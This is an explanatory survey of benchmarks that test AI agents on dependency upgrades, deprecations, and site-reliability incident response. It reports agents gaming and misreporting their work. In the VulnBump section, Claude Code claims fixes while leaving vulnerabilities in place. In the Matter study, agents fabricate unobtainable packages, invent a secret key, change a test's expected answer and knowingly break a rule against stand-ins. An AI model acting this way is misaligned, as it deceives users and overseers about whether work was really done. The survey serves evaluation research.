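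In this task, a test that passed before the upgrade fails afterwards. That would be a regression in an ordinary bug fix, but here the test is out of date, and changing the code to restore the old answer would undo part of the upgrade. The agent has to check the library's documentation or source to find out whether the old or new answer is right. It also has to repair ArcadeDB's code for comparing Gremlin values, which relied on an exception that the new engine no longer has.

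In the earlier results, GPT-5.5 passed this task in OpenCode but not in the other three harnesses, and Opus 4.8 also passed only in OpenCode. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved far fewer tasks overall, passed in both OpenCode and Copilot CLI. Each model had only one attempt per harness, so this pattern may be largely due to chance.

The percentages depend on who labels the failures and how. For the November results, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra labelled the failures. In the earlier set, which had nine categories, 7 of the 99 failures of GPT-5.5 in Codex were labelled as a wrong cause, compared with 28.6% of failures in November. Agents are unlikely to have become so much worse at diagnosis, so most of the change probably comes from the labelling. Incomplete migration and wrong output were the two largest categories for GPT-5.5 in Codex in the earlier set as well.

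### What helps an agent upgrade

The answer to an upgrade problem often lies outside the project, for example in the release notes, a migration guide or the new version's source code. On DepBench, GPT-5.5 read the installed library's code in 141 to 170 of its 203 runs, depending on the harness, but looked at documentation or release notes in only 20 to 75. More reading did not clearly lead to better results. Gemini 3.5 Flash in Claude Code consulted documentation in 110 runs, more than any other pair of model and harness, and solved 53 tasks.

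A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Luo and colleagues tested a skill for upgrades, DepUpgrader, and report relative gains of 15.0% and 6.1%. For a pair that already solves 100 tasks, a 15.0% gain would mean 15 more tasks, or about seven percentage points, and a 6.1% gain would mean six more, or about three points. Two runs of the same agent might differ by as much as the smaller gain.

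*DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied more directly what information to give the model. Its benchmark, a different one also named DepBench, has 95 upgrades across ten well-known migrations, such as JUnit 4 to 5 in Java and Vue 2 to 3 in JavaScript. Each upgraded project fails its own tests until the model repairs it. Adding the raw changelog lowered agents' pass rates by up to 23.2 percentage points, because a changelog mixes a few relevant changes with many irrelevant ones. Pass rates rose when the model received the same material as a short list of migration rules. Similarly, agents in *SWE-Chain* broke far less of the old behaviour with a clear specification than with raw release notes.

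GPT-5.5 fixed 89.5% of the 95 upgrades in a single response when given the rules, a list of the affected places in the code and advice for the type of change. That is far above its best score in the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, but these tasks are easier because the model receives about ten relevant source files, so it doesn't have to search the project for them, and has probably seen many examples of such popular migrations in training. The best methods solved only 65% to 70% of the upgrades that required a new way of structuring the code, such as Vue 3's.

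### Newer models and security upgrades

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have come out since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest models that Luo and colleagues tested. They used GPT-6 Astra to label failures for the benchmark but did not test it. The newer models would probably score above 49.3%, but they have no DepBench scores yet.

VulnBump gives some idea of what a newer model can do. It tests Claude Sonnet 5.5 on upgrades that remove known security holes. Pasiunaite and colleagues, who ran the tests, work at Snyk, which sells a scanner for vulnerable dependencies. An attempt passes only if the dependencies install, a new scan no longer finds the targeted vulnerabilities, the project builds and every test that passed before still passes.

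| Method | All 307 upgrades | The 163 that a plain bump doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Install the recommended version, no agent | 46.9% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 59.6% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code with Snyk's scan results | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Snyk's own agent | 90.2% | 82.2% |

The last column is closer to DepBench because its upgrades take more than a new version number. On these upgrades, the same model ranged from 36.2% to 82.2% depending on its tools and information. The ranking comes from Snyk, which made the best-performing agent, the benchmark and the scanner that judges the result. Claude Code on its own had no access to that scanner, so it could not check whether Snyk still considered its chosen version vulnerable.

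Major upgrades were harder for every agent. Claude Code passed 70% of the non-major upgrades and 42% of the major ones, and Snyk's agent passed 96% and 81%. All three agents failed another 23 upgrades, mostly to new versions of Java frameworks such as Spring.

The most useful finding is that an agent can avoid the upgrade and still do well on the other three checks. The agents scored almost the same on those checks, at 92.8% to 93.8%, and an agent that changed nothing would do even better, since the project worked to begin with. Of Claude Code's 124 failures without the scan, 107 left the vulnerability in place, and in 70 of these it claimed to have fixed the problem. DepBench reduces the risk of passing an agent that avoids the upgrade because its hidden tests belong to the new version. But its four-state check proves only that the developers' repair fails without the upgrade. An agent could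 in principle write a different repair that passes on the old version, and Luo and colleagues list better checks for downgrades as future work.

### A bad upgrade at Spotify

Real projects rely on their own automatic checks rather than hidden tests, and a faulty upgrade can pass all of them. This happened in 2026 at Spotify, which runs nearly 3,000 services. Tyson Singer reports in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026) that an automated dependency upgrade passed the company's checks, failed in production and affected users.

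Spotify has automated more of this work than most companies. Its system for changing many services at once merges the vast majority of changes without human review, provided they pass safety checks. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) still described moderately complex migrations as work for many people. By the following autumn, according to Singer, agents had helped move the company's backend services to a new version of Java in three days. Spotify also keeps approved versions of many Java libraries in one central file, so a project can upgrade them all by changing one line. The company tests these versions together before approving them, which prevents many conflicts, but any fault the tests missed would spread to the projects that upgraded.

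Singer doesn't name the library or say whether an AI agent made the change, so the case isn't evidence that agents write worse upgrades than people. It does show that an upgrade can pass its tests and still cause damage. The company is now strengthening its checks, making changes easier to undo and scheduling automated changes for the hours when the team that owns a service is at work. The last two measures are meant to shorten the damage when a bad upgrade still gets through. DepBench can't give credit for either, because it grades the code once and has no running service.

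### One bump at a time

DepBench also tests each bump alone. Every task starts from a healthy project, so an agent never has to continue from a migration it left half finished the month before. This matters because SWE-Maintain showed that agents rarely repair their own earlier failures.

A real project usually has several upgrades waiting, and they can block each other. The online shop's payment library might need version 3 of a networking library, which the shop's chart library doesn't support yet. The maintainer has to update the chart library first, wait for a compatible release or replace one of the libraries. An agent can handle each bump well and still choose an order that prevents the shop from completing its upgrades.

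*SWE-Chain* puts upgrades in a series, but its agent writes the library's next release, whereas the DepBench agent maintains a project that uses the library. *SWE-Chain* also pins the versions of some outside packages for a whole chain and blocks agents from installing others, so the agent isn't responding to changes in its dependencies.

DepBench tells the agent which version to install, a choice agents don't always make well on their own. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by humans. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a vulnerability that was already public when they opened the pull request 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for humans. The agents could have avoided these vulnerabilities by checking.

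## Deprecations and API migrations: repairs that are accepted but wrong

In DepBench, the old code stops working as soon as the agent installs the new library. A deprecation leaves more time, because the old and new interfaces usually both work until the removal date. The shop whose payment interface closes on March 1 has about five months to switch, compare the two interfaces and go back if something looks wrong. A test of deprecations therefore has to check both whether the agent switched before the removal date and whether the new code still does what the old code did.

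Not every deprecation gives users time to migrate before the old call stops working. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) traced 830 deprecated classes, functions and methods in 33 libraries by running the same old call in successive releases. In 68.6% of cases, the call still worked in the release that announced the deprecation. In the rest, it had already stopped working, so the announcement explained the failure but came too late to warn users.

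The date a library deletes old code can also differ from the date calls to it start failing. SciPy, a library for scientific computing, removed the original definition of one function in version 1.8.0 but kept forwarding calls to its replacement. He and Xiao saw at least one of the two events in 753 cases, and in 190 of those the events fell in different releases. A test would have to run the old call to find the real deadline.

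### Most projects move after the shutdown

A project that misses a library's deadline can usually stay on the old version for a while, but every request to a hosted service fails once the provider switches it off. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studies a common case, programs that send requests to a commercial language model. Kim collected 3,933 GitHub commits that appeared to move a project away from a model or interface that its provider had shut down by the time of the study. After correcting for commits that were not migrations, Kim estimates that 82% of the migrations came after the shutdown date.

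The share of late migrations varied with the length of notice. It was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days of notice, and 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year. The relationship is loose, though, since 97% of migrations from one OpenAI model were late despite 183 days of notice. Leaving the Assistants API also means rewriting code rather than changing a model's name, which may push people to plan ahead.

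A late migration doesn't always mean a broken program. Two people checked some late migrations by hand and labelled 40% of them as repairs to a live system and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure. Some programs had failed quietly, because their error handling turned the provider's refusal into an ordinary-looking answer. For example, a program that identified breeds always answered "Golden Retriever".

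Experience with earlier retirements didn't seem to make migrations more timely. In 85 repositories that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% were late on later occasions. An agent that copied the habits in its training data would probably also wait for the failure before migrating.

### The same obligation on a new runtime

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a check before release accepts a faulty repair. (Xiaobo Chen, the first author, is not the Chen who led SWE-CI.) Its 73 small tasks are based on 60 documented changes in three runtimes, the programs that execute other code: Python 3.9 to 3.12, Node.js 20 to 24 and the SQLite database shell 3.51 to 3.54. Some of these changes remove deprecated features, such as Python's `imp` module.

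In 34 of the tasks, the old code raises an error on the new runtime. In 25, it runs but gives a different result. Another seven have no correct repair among the options, and the last seven are controls that the upgrade doesn't affect.

One of the silent changes concerns `sum()`, which adds decimal numbers more accurately in Python 3.12 than it did before. Suppose the shop's books store daily totals that the old version computed, and the migrated code has to reproduce them exactly. Here is how three possible versions would fare:

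| Code | Charges of 5.00 and 7.50 | Ten charges of 0.10 | Matches the books? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code on Python 3.9 | 12.5 | 0.9999999999999999 | yes |
| Same code on Python 3.12 | 12.5 | 1.0 | no |
| `round(sum(charges), 2)` on 3.12 | 12.5 | 1.0 | no |
| A loop that adds one charge at a time, on 3.12 | 12.5 | 0.9999999999999999 | yes |

The two versions give the same result on the first input and different results on the second. The more accurate answer is wrong here because the result must match the books. In DepBench's ArcadeDB task, by contrast, the agent had to give up the old answer. No general rule about keeping old behaviour covers both cases, so an agent has to work out which results people still rely on.

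For most of the study, a repair meant choosing from a short menu of code fragments. A typical task had only about five possible programs, so the researchers could run them all and count every wrong one that passed. They counted a repair as correct if, on hidden inputs, it met the task's requirement, gave the same output as the old program did on the old runtime and left the same files behind.

### One well-chosen input

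The release check ran each repair on some visible inputs and tested the output against the requirement. Chen and colleagues kept the requirement fixed and varied the inputs. They started with typical inputs a developer might try first, then added one edge input, chosen from the release note to exercise the documented change, such as the ten charges of 0.10. In another version, a language model wrote up to three extra inputs. It received the release note, the requirement and a typical example, but not the program or the hidden inputs. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old runtime.

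| Inputs in the release check | Wrong repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% |
| Plus one input from the model | 13.0% |
| Plus up to three inputs from the model | 7.0% |
| Plus up to three, without those the model marked as no longer binding | 15.7% |
| Plus the researchers' edge input | 6.5% |

All five checks, including the stricter ones, blocked the same 1.0% of correct repairs on this menu. For the check in the fourth row, the researchers asked the model to mark any input for which the old output no longer mattered, then dropped those inputs. This backfired because the model tended to mark the inputs that revealed the change.

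The 41% is the share of wrong programs in the candidate set that passed, not the rate at which agents ship bad code, and it depends on which programs the set contains. In a larger set, the share fell to 27.8% on typical inputs and 4.5% with the edge input. When the researchers added wrong programs designed to match the old output on typical inputs, 16.8% of those passed even with the edge input. A repair whose threshold is slightly off, or that treats too many cases as special, can be right on that one input and wrong on nearby ones.

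Four models also chose repairs themselves, each making 456 attempts per set of inputs. They could see the inputs and could revise once after a failed check. Adding the edge input reduced the number of wrong repairs that passed from 98 to 24 for Qwen3-8B, from 71 to 8 for gpt-oss-20b and from 22 to 7 for GPT-5.6-Luna, the strongest of the four. The number of correct completions didn't fall for any of them.

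### How much a pass is worth

The more realistic part of the study let three models write whole programs, four for each of 52 tasks. A reader who sees only that a program passed wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and the paper's counts give the answer:

| Model | Programs that ran: correct / wrong | Wrong among those that passed on typical inputs | Wrong among those that also passed the edge input |
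|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 / 43 | 25 of 119 (21%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 109 / 65 | 47 of 156 (30%) | 9 of 118 (8%) |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 176 / 23 | 17 of 193 (9%) | 12 of 188 (6%) |

For the two weaker models, the edge input removed most of the risk. Luna made far fewer mistakes, but they were harder to catch. The edge input caught only 5 of the 17 wrong programs that had passed on typical inputs, so Luna's accepted programs were about as unreliable as those of the weaker models. This suggests that better models may not make checking easier, but the result rests on only 23 wrong programs from nine of the documented changes, and the study includes no flagship model.

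Each model also wrote its own tests by stating what its program should output for a few inputs. These expected outputs were often wrong, so checking against them would have rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs and 13% of Luna's. Running the old program is a better source of expected outputs, but someone has to do this before the old runtime or service disappears. The best time to record the old behaviour is during the deprecation period, when both versions are available.

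The hidden checks call for some caution. The researchers wrote both the edge inputs and the hidden inputs, and an AI audit objected to the definition of a correct result in 34 of the 73 tasks. Three human reviewers, including the first author, checked 40 of the definitions for excessive strictness and upheld none of the audit's 11 objections of that kind. Nobody has reviewed the other kinds of objection by hand. The study also failed to meet the criterion for strong evidence that it had set in advance. The large effect of an edge input is still convincing because it reappeared in 15 changes that the researchers added after they first saw it (from 47.1% to 6.1%).

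### Programming removals into a test

All of these tasks change the runtime once. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) built ProEvolve, which changes a test environment several times in a row. Its agents act as customer service staff for an online shop or an airline, with tools such as "look up an order" or "search flights", and don't write code. ProEvolve is relevant here because it deliberately removes tools and measures what happens.

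ProEvolve describes the environment as a graph. The nodes are pieces of data, such as a customer's ID or an order's contents, and the links are the relations and tools that lead from one piece to another. A language model then makes three kinds of change in a fixed order:

1. It adds a capability, such as price alerts, with the data and tools that this needs.
2. It adds shortcuts, such as a single tool that returns all the refunds for an order.
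3. It removes something, and the links that depended on it go too.

After each change, a model rewrites the environment's code, automatic tests check it, and the system generates new customer requests that fit the new version. The shop has 50 such histories, each with four versions including the original, and 3,000 tasks in total.

For removals, the software proposes candidates and a model picks one. The model is instructed to choose a realistic removal that challenges an agent, preferably one with alternatives that the agent must find. It also writes a reason, a summary of the impact and a workaround. In one airline version, the tool that searches for direct flights disappears, and the suggested workaround is to use the general flight search and pick out the non-stop flights. In one shop version, the cart service is down for maintenance, which disables five tools. The agent can't restore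 the cart, but it can still help customers browse and tell them to note the products they want. ProEvolve treats both changes as deprecations, although the second is an outage.

The score is the share of steps in a customer's request for which the agent obtained the required information.

| Model | Starting version | After the shortcuts | After the removal | Tool calls per task, start → removal |
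|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 8.1 → 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 4.7 → 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 6.7 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 9.5 → 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 3.6 → 3.9 |

After the removal, four of the five models did worse than on the starting version, and all five did worse than on the version just before the removal. GPT-5 made more than twice as many tool calls as at the start, which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated attempts to use tools that no longer existed.

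The drop can't all be attributed to the removal, because each version has its own tasks. The researchers attributed roughly a fifth to a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's failures to requests that no available tool could satisfy. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones would probably recover better.

The result on memory matters more for long-term maintenance. In one condition, agents also received records of their work on earlier versions. After the removal, these records lowered the scores of four of the five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which fell from 0.45 to 0.33. An agent that has maintained a system for months will have many such records, and some will describe interfaces that no longer exist.

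### No test yet has a notice period

ProEvolve's deprecation notice describes changes that have already taken effect. No published test appears to give an agent a notice period and a removal date. Coding tests also start after the change. *JMigBench* (2026), for example, gives a model Java 8 code to convert to Java 11 and checks whether the outdated calls are gone. The model Codestral removed 31.8% of them. This check is useful but narrow, because code can drop every outdated call and still produce wrong results.

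A test with a notice period would be easy to score. Suppose the notice about the shop's payment interface arrives on October 1 and the test saves a copy of the code every week. The grader runs each copy with the old interface switched off, and the first copy that passes shows when the shop was ready. With only a single grade in April, an agent that migrated in November would get the same mark as one that fixed the checkout on March 3, after two days of failed payments. This design needs a simulated calendar, which SCLATE supplies.

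It would also need to check that the agent didn't migrate too early, for instance to a replacement that doesn't yet support refunds. The overlap period exists partly so that users can find such gaps, and an agent that reported one in November without changing any code would be doing its job well.

### When the agent can't get the package

Sometimes an agent has no legitimate way to complete a repair. A provider may withdraw a package, or the replacement may need a password that the agent doesn't have. The correct response is to stop and report the problem. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested whether agents do this.

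Matter, at Uppsala University, built four small projects that each need a package the agent can't obtain. For example, one package is on a server that requires credentials, and another is available only inside a company's network. The agent must set up the project so that its tests run. The tests can pass only if the agent writes a substitute for the package or alters the tests, so every pass counts as fabrication.

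In the first runs, which used the existing project-setup harnesses Repo2Run and SetupX, agents fabricated the package almost every time, and both harnesses reported success. SetupX's agent did find the original components when they were publicly available, as in three real projects from which Matter had removed them. In a fourth project, the missing piece was a secret key, so the agent invented one and changed the test's expected answer to match.

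Matter then added a rule that the agent must report a missing package instead of writing a stand-in for it. With Qwen3.5-Plus in SetupX, fabrication fell from 16 of 16 runs to 15 of 24 when the rule was in the prompt. When the rule was in the project's contributor guide, agents fabricated in 21 of 24 runs, and many never opened the guide.

Some agents acknowledged the rule and broke it anyway. One noted that the rule forbade a stand-in, checked whether it could reach the package server, and then wrote its own version of the package, calling this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Another restated the rule correctly, including the instruction to report failure, and then decided that it was only supplying what the project required. The explanations in these notes may not be the agents' actual reasons.

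To find out what does work, Matter built a simpler harness and ran two models on two of the impossible projects, 16 times per condition.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus: runs that fabricated | GPT-5.6-Luna: runs that fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
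| The policy, the tool and a rule that names stand-in packages | 2 | 0 |
| A strict prompt that names stand-in packages | 3 | 0 |
| The strict prompt and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Giving agents a way to report problems had no effect until the instructions also specified what was forbidden. With the strict prompt alone, Qwen mostly stopped fabricating but kept working, and 13 of its runs reached the step limit. The combination of the strict prompt and a way to report problems didn't carry over easily to the other harnesses. In Repo2Run, agents still passed the tests in 13 to 16 of 16 runs until Matter replaced a prompt that kept urging them to make the tests pass. The agents still set up a control project with an available package every time, so they weren't simply giving up more often.

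Two models and two impossible projects are too few to show how common this is in ordinary work, and neither model is a flagship. However common it is, a benchmark that rewards only passing tests gives full marks for a fake payment library that approves every payment, and none to an agent that reports that it can't get the real one. A maintenance test should include some tasks for which the right answer is a report, like the seven tasks without a correct repair in *Accepted but Wrong*. It should also rebuild the project from its declared dependencies on a clean machine before grading. That would expose a fake package that exists only where the agent installed it, though not one that the agent copied into the project's own code.

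## SRE-Marathon: outages arriving on a schedule

Most of the tests so far don't cover site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of looking after a running service. SRE tests break a running system on purpose, a method called fault injection, to see whether the agent can find and repair the damage. Most inject one fault at a time, but SRE-Marathon keeps injecting faults for an hour, whether or not the agent has fixed the earlier ones.

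### One incident at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a live test with 90 separate problems. Each one starts an application on Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across a group of machines and restarts them when they crash. The test's software injects a fault, such as a wrong network port, while simulated users keep sending requests. The agent has 30 minutes, and it can read logs and measurements and run commands.

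The agent makes two submissions. The first is a written diagnosis, which a language model marks against nine yes-or-no questions. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdict matched a human expert's 95% of the time. The second reports that the repair is finished, and software then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

Clark and colleagues ran every problem with and without noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the real fault. Two of these disturbances started every five minutes and lasted two minutes each. The table includes Stratus, an agent designed for SRE work.

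| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without → with noise | Successful repair, without → with noise | Both in the same run, without → with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

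Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis, because agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. Some found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating. Noise affected repair less for most agents. Even after a wrong diagnosis, agents restored the system in 22% to 62% of runs, either because a familiar symptom suggested a remedy that happened to work or because they saw that the failure persisted and tried something else.

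Thirteen of the problems use kinds of failure that earlier tests lacked, and agents did much worse on these. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 28.2% of them, compared with 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks. One of the 13 is a metastable failure, where a system stays broken after the original trigger has gone. The test sets a hotel booking site to give up on any internal call after 50 milliseconds and to retry up to 30 times, then briefly slows the site's processors. Calls time out, the retries add load, and the load causes more timeouts. Agents usually found the aggressive retry settings or the overloaded processors, but none identified both.

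ORCA-bench (2026) also presents fixed incidents, through simulated tools or recorded data. It includes 195 control tasks in which nothing is wrong, so an agent can't do well by always blaming something. Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score, 47%, on ITBench-AA, a diagnosis test that Artificial Analysis developed with IBM.

These tests measure fairly well how an agent handles a single outage. But each outage ends before the next one starts, so the agent never has to choose between two outages or work out which alerts belong to which outage.

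### Sixty faults in sixty minutes

SRE-Marathon uses three demonstration applications: Astronomy Shop, Online Boutique and Train Ticket. Each is made of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network, so a fault in a currency converter may first show up as failed checkouts. The smallest application has 11 services and the largest has 41 running components. A run uses one application and goes like this:

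1. Before the run, the test's software draws a list of faults from a catalogue of 700. It uses a random number generator that starts from a fixed value, called a seed. The same seed always gives the same faults in the same order, which makes it possible to compare agents.
2. About 60 faults arrive over 60 minutes, and the intensity of the schedule grows fourfold during that time.
3. Each fault stays in place for 4 to 12 minutes. The software then reverts it, even if the agent has done nothing.
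4. Every 120 seconds the software starts the agent for a turn of up to 110 seconds. The agent gets the full history of alerts and a workspace where its files survive from one turn to the next.
5. After the last fault, the run continues for 30 minutes of observation.

If a typical fault lasts eight minutes, about eight are active at any time. The agent sees alerts but isn't told about the faults behind them. Fixed rules trigger the alerts. For example, one fires when more than 10% of requests at the application's entrance fail for a minute. One fault can set off several alerts, and two faults can set off the same one.

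The agent has ten tools for reading the system's state. It can also restart or scale up a service, roll it back to its previous version, change a setting or submit a code patch. Before most repairs, it must report the incident it is trying to fix.

SRE-Marathon schedules faults by turn rather than by minute. The software injects and reverts faults between turns, and the next turn starts only when those changes are in place. Deploying a faulty release can take minutes, so some runs last longer than 90 minutes, but every agent faces the same faults at the same turns. If the schedule used wall-clock time, slow deployments would give different agents different outages.

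### What breaks, and how often

The proportions of each type of fault come from *How to Fight Production Incidents* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022), a Microsoft study of 152 severe incidents in a large cloud service. Satarin (2023) identifies the service as Microsoft Teams. The table applies the study's proportions to a run of 60 faults, with examples from SRE-Marathon's catalogue.

| Cause | Share at Microsoft | Faults out of 60 | Example in SRE-Marathon |
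|---|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 27.0% | 16 | A price check rejects prices below one dollar |
| Dependency failure | 16.4% | 10 | A service that others call becomes slow or unreachable |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% | 9 | A service runs out of processor time or network ports |
| Deployment error | 13.2% | 8 | A release refers to a program image that doesn't exist |
| Configuration bug | 12.5% | 8 | One service looks for another on the wrong port |
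| Database or network | 10.5% | 6 | A network name stops resolving |
| Authentication failure | 4.6% | 3 | A program loses a permission it needs to start |

A "dependency" here is another running service, while in DepBench it is a library.

SRE-Marathon can follow these proportions only loosely. Its catalogue has 224 code bugs but only 13 infrastructure faults, one of which is for Online Boutique. It has no database or network faults for Online Boutique or Train Ticket, so runs on those two applications can't match the proportions. The proportions also come from one company's incidents, and the study left out about 35% of them because they lacked a complete written analysis.

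In the same study, Microsoft staff ended 22.4% of incidents by rolling back to an earlier version and 21.1% by changing the infrastructure, for example by adding capacity. They ended only 7.9% with a code fix and 13.2% with a configuration fix, although code or configuration bugs caused about 40% of the incidents. A test that accepted only a corrected program would therefore penalise normal practice. SRE-Marathon gives the same credit for a rollback as for a patch.

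### Bugs that arrive as improvements

Some faults reach the application as ordinary software releases. The researchers wrote each one by hand as a plausible feature or tidy-up that rests on a wrong assumption, and it passes its tests. It then goes through the same build pipeline that the agent can use for repairs. Here is an invented version of the price check in the table, for a shop that stores a price's dollars and cents separately:

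```
def valid_price(dollars, cents):
    return dollars > 0
```

A test with a price of 12.50 passes. In production, a postcard that costs 0.80 has 0 dollars and 80 cents, so the shop refuses to sell it. The fix could be a rollback or a patch that also looks at the cents. In the release's description, the new check sounds like a reasonable safeguard against invalid prices, so the agent has to connect it with the rise in failed requests.

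The researchers tested each of these faults on a live system by comparing the five minutes before the release with the five minutes after it. They kept a fault only if its error message appeared and it caused enough visible trouble, such as four server errors per minute or a restart. This ensures that agents have something to find, but it excludes defects that take days to show or that produce wrong answers without an error. The program Kim found that always answered "Golden Retriever" would be excluded because it raised no error.

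### Marathon-Score

The scorer checks each fault at three stages: correlation, location and repair. A fault counts as correlated if the agent groups one of the fault's alerts into an incident that the scorer can match to that fault. The scorer matches incidents to faults one-to-one, so an agent that files all its alerts as a single incident matches at most one fault. A fault counts as located if the agent's diagnosis names both the service at fault and the specific cause, such as a release or a setting. It counts as repaired if a check of its symptom returns to healthy before the software reverts the fault and stays healthy until then.

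Each stage is 1 or 0, and later stages count only if the earlier ones succeeded:

```
credit = (correlated
          + correlated × located
          + correlated × located × repaired) / 3

Marathon-Score = 100 × (sum of all credits) / (number of faults)
```

Suppose a run has 60 faults. The agent correlates 45 of them, locates 24 of those and repairs one of the 24:

| How far the agent got | Faults | Credit for each | Total credit |
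|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated, located and repaired | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correlated and located | 23 | 2/3 | 15.33 |
| Correlated only | 21 | 1/3 | 7.00 |
| Not correlated | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The credits add up to 23.33, and 100 × 23.33 / 60 gives a score of 38.9. A single attempt at a forbidden operation, even one the system blocks, would halve the score to 19.4. The forbidden operations are reading secrets such as passwords, deleting a whole group of services and editing the benchmark's own rules. No agent tried any of them.

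The one repair in the example adds only 0.6 points. An agent that located every fault and repaired none would score 66.7, so a respectable score is weak evidence that the service recovered. The formula also gives no credit for a repair without a correct diagnosis, even though customers benefit from a working checkout either way.

Incidents that match no fault don't lower the score either, which helps an agent that files many separate incidents. ORBIT, which the researchers built for the benchmark, sorts alerts into incidents with fixed code before it calls a model. It correlated 76.8% of faults but located almost none.

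### Almost no repairs

The researchers tested ten methods, nine of them with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each of the 19 combinations of method and model ran once on each of the three applications, and the table gives averages for nine of them. Degradation is the harm to users as a percentage of the harm in a run where nobody acted, so a figure above 100% means users were worse off than if nobody had acted.

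| Method | Model | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Marathon-Score | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 | 92.1% |
| Runbook | none | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 | 111.0% |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 | 84.5% |
| COCA | GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4% | 25.3% | 1.1% | 28.0 | 87.6% |
| ORBIT | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 25.9 | 98.6% |
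| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 | 86.9% |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 23.5 | 150.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 | 85.6% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 | 80.7% |

Runbook came second without using a language model. It opens one incident for each service named in the alerts and looks up a response in a fixed table. It rolls back if requests are failing or slow, adds copies if a service is unavailable, and restarts the service for most other problems. It also had the highest repair rate, 2.4%, but that is only about four faults in three runs.

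Keep-agent groups alerts by the service or page they name, using the rules of Keep, an open-source alert platform. It then makes one model call per turn to propose causes and repairs. RAG makes the same call with the same information but leaves the grouping to the model. Keep-agent scored 41.3 to RAG's 23.5 with Kimi K2.5, and 31.3 to 8.2 with Luna. The methods are otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that fixed rules group alerts better than these models do.

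Codex and Claude Code did badly, but they ran on the same two models, so the results don't show how they would perform with the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers also switched off both agents' command line, leaving them only the benchmark's tools. This is a handicap for agents that normally do much of their work in a shell.

As the faults accumulated, most agents wrote more reports without making more repairs. ReAct, a simple loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls, went from 3.9 to 35.5 reports per turn during a run, while its reading calls rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. When agents acted, they mostly chose the right service but the wrong remedy. Of ReAct's 46 actions, 44 targeted services with active faults that it never repaired.

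The schedule also affects the score. ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on Astronomy Shop with three seeds, one of which ran on different hardware. All the methods in the table faced the same schedule, which makes the comparison fairer, but a gap of a few points between two of them could easily reverse with another seed.

### The same fault in two runs

A bad image tag is one of the simplest faults in the catalogue. An image is a packaged copy of a program, and its tag identifies the version. If a release specifies a tag that doesn't exist, Kubernetes can't start the new version, and the fix is to roll back to the previous one.

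On Online Boutique, the fault hit the checkout service at minute 62, when four other faults were active. The schedule had drifted past its nominal hour. Keep-agent grouped the alerts, identified the service and the bad release, and rolled the release back at minute 65. The symptom check was passing by minute 70 and kept passing until the software reverted the fault at minute 72. Keep-agent earned full credit for this fault.

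On Astronomy Shop, Claude Code also identified the right service. It first made two configuration changes that had no effect, then tried to edit the deployment file, but the benchmark's safety layer rejected the edit. It rolled the service back at minute 52, and the software reverted the fault at minute 54, before the rollback took effect. Claude Code received no credit for repairing the fault.

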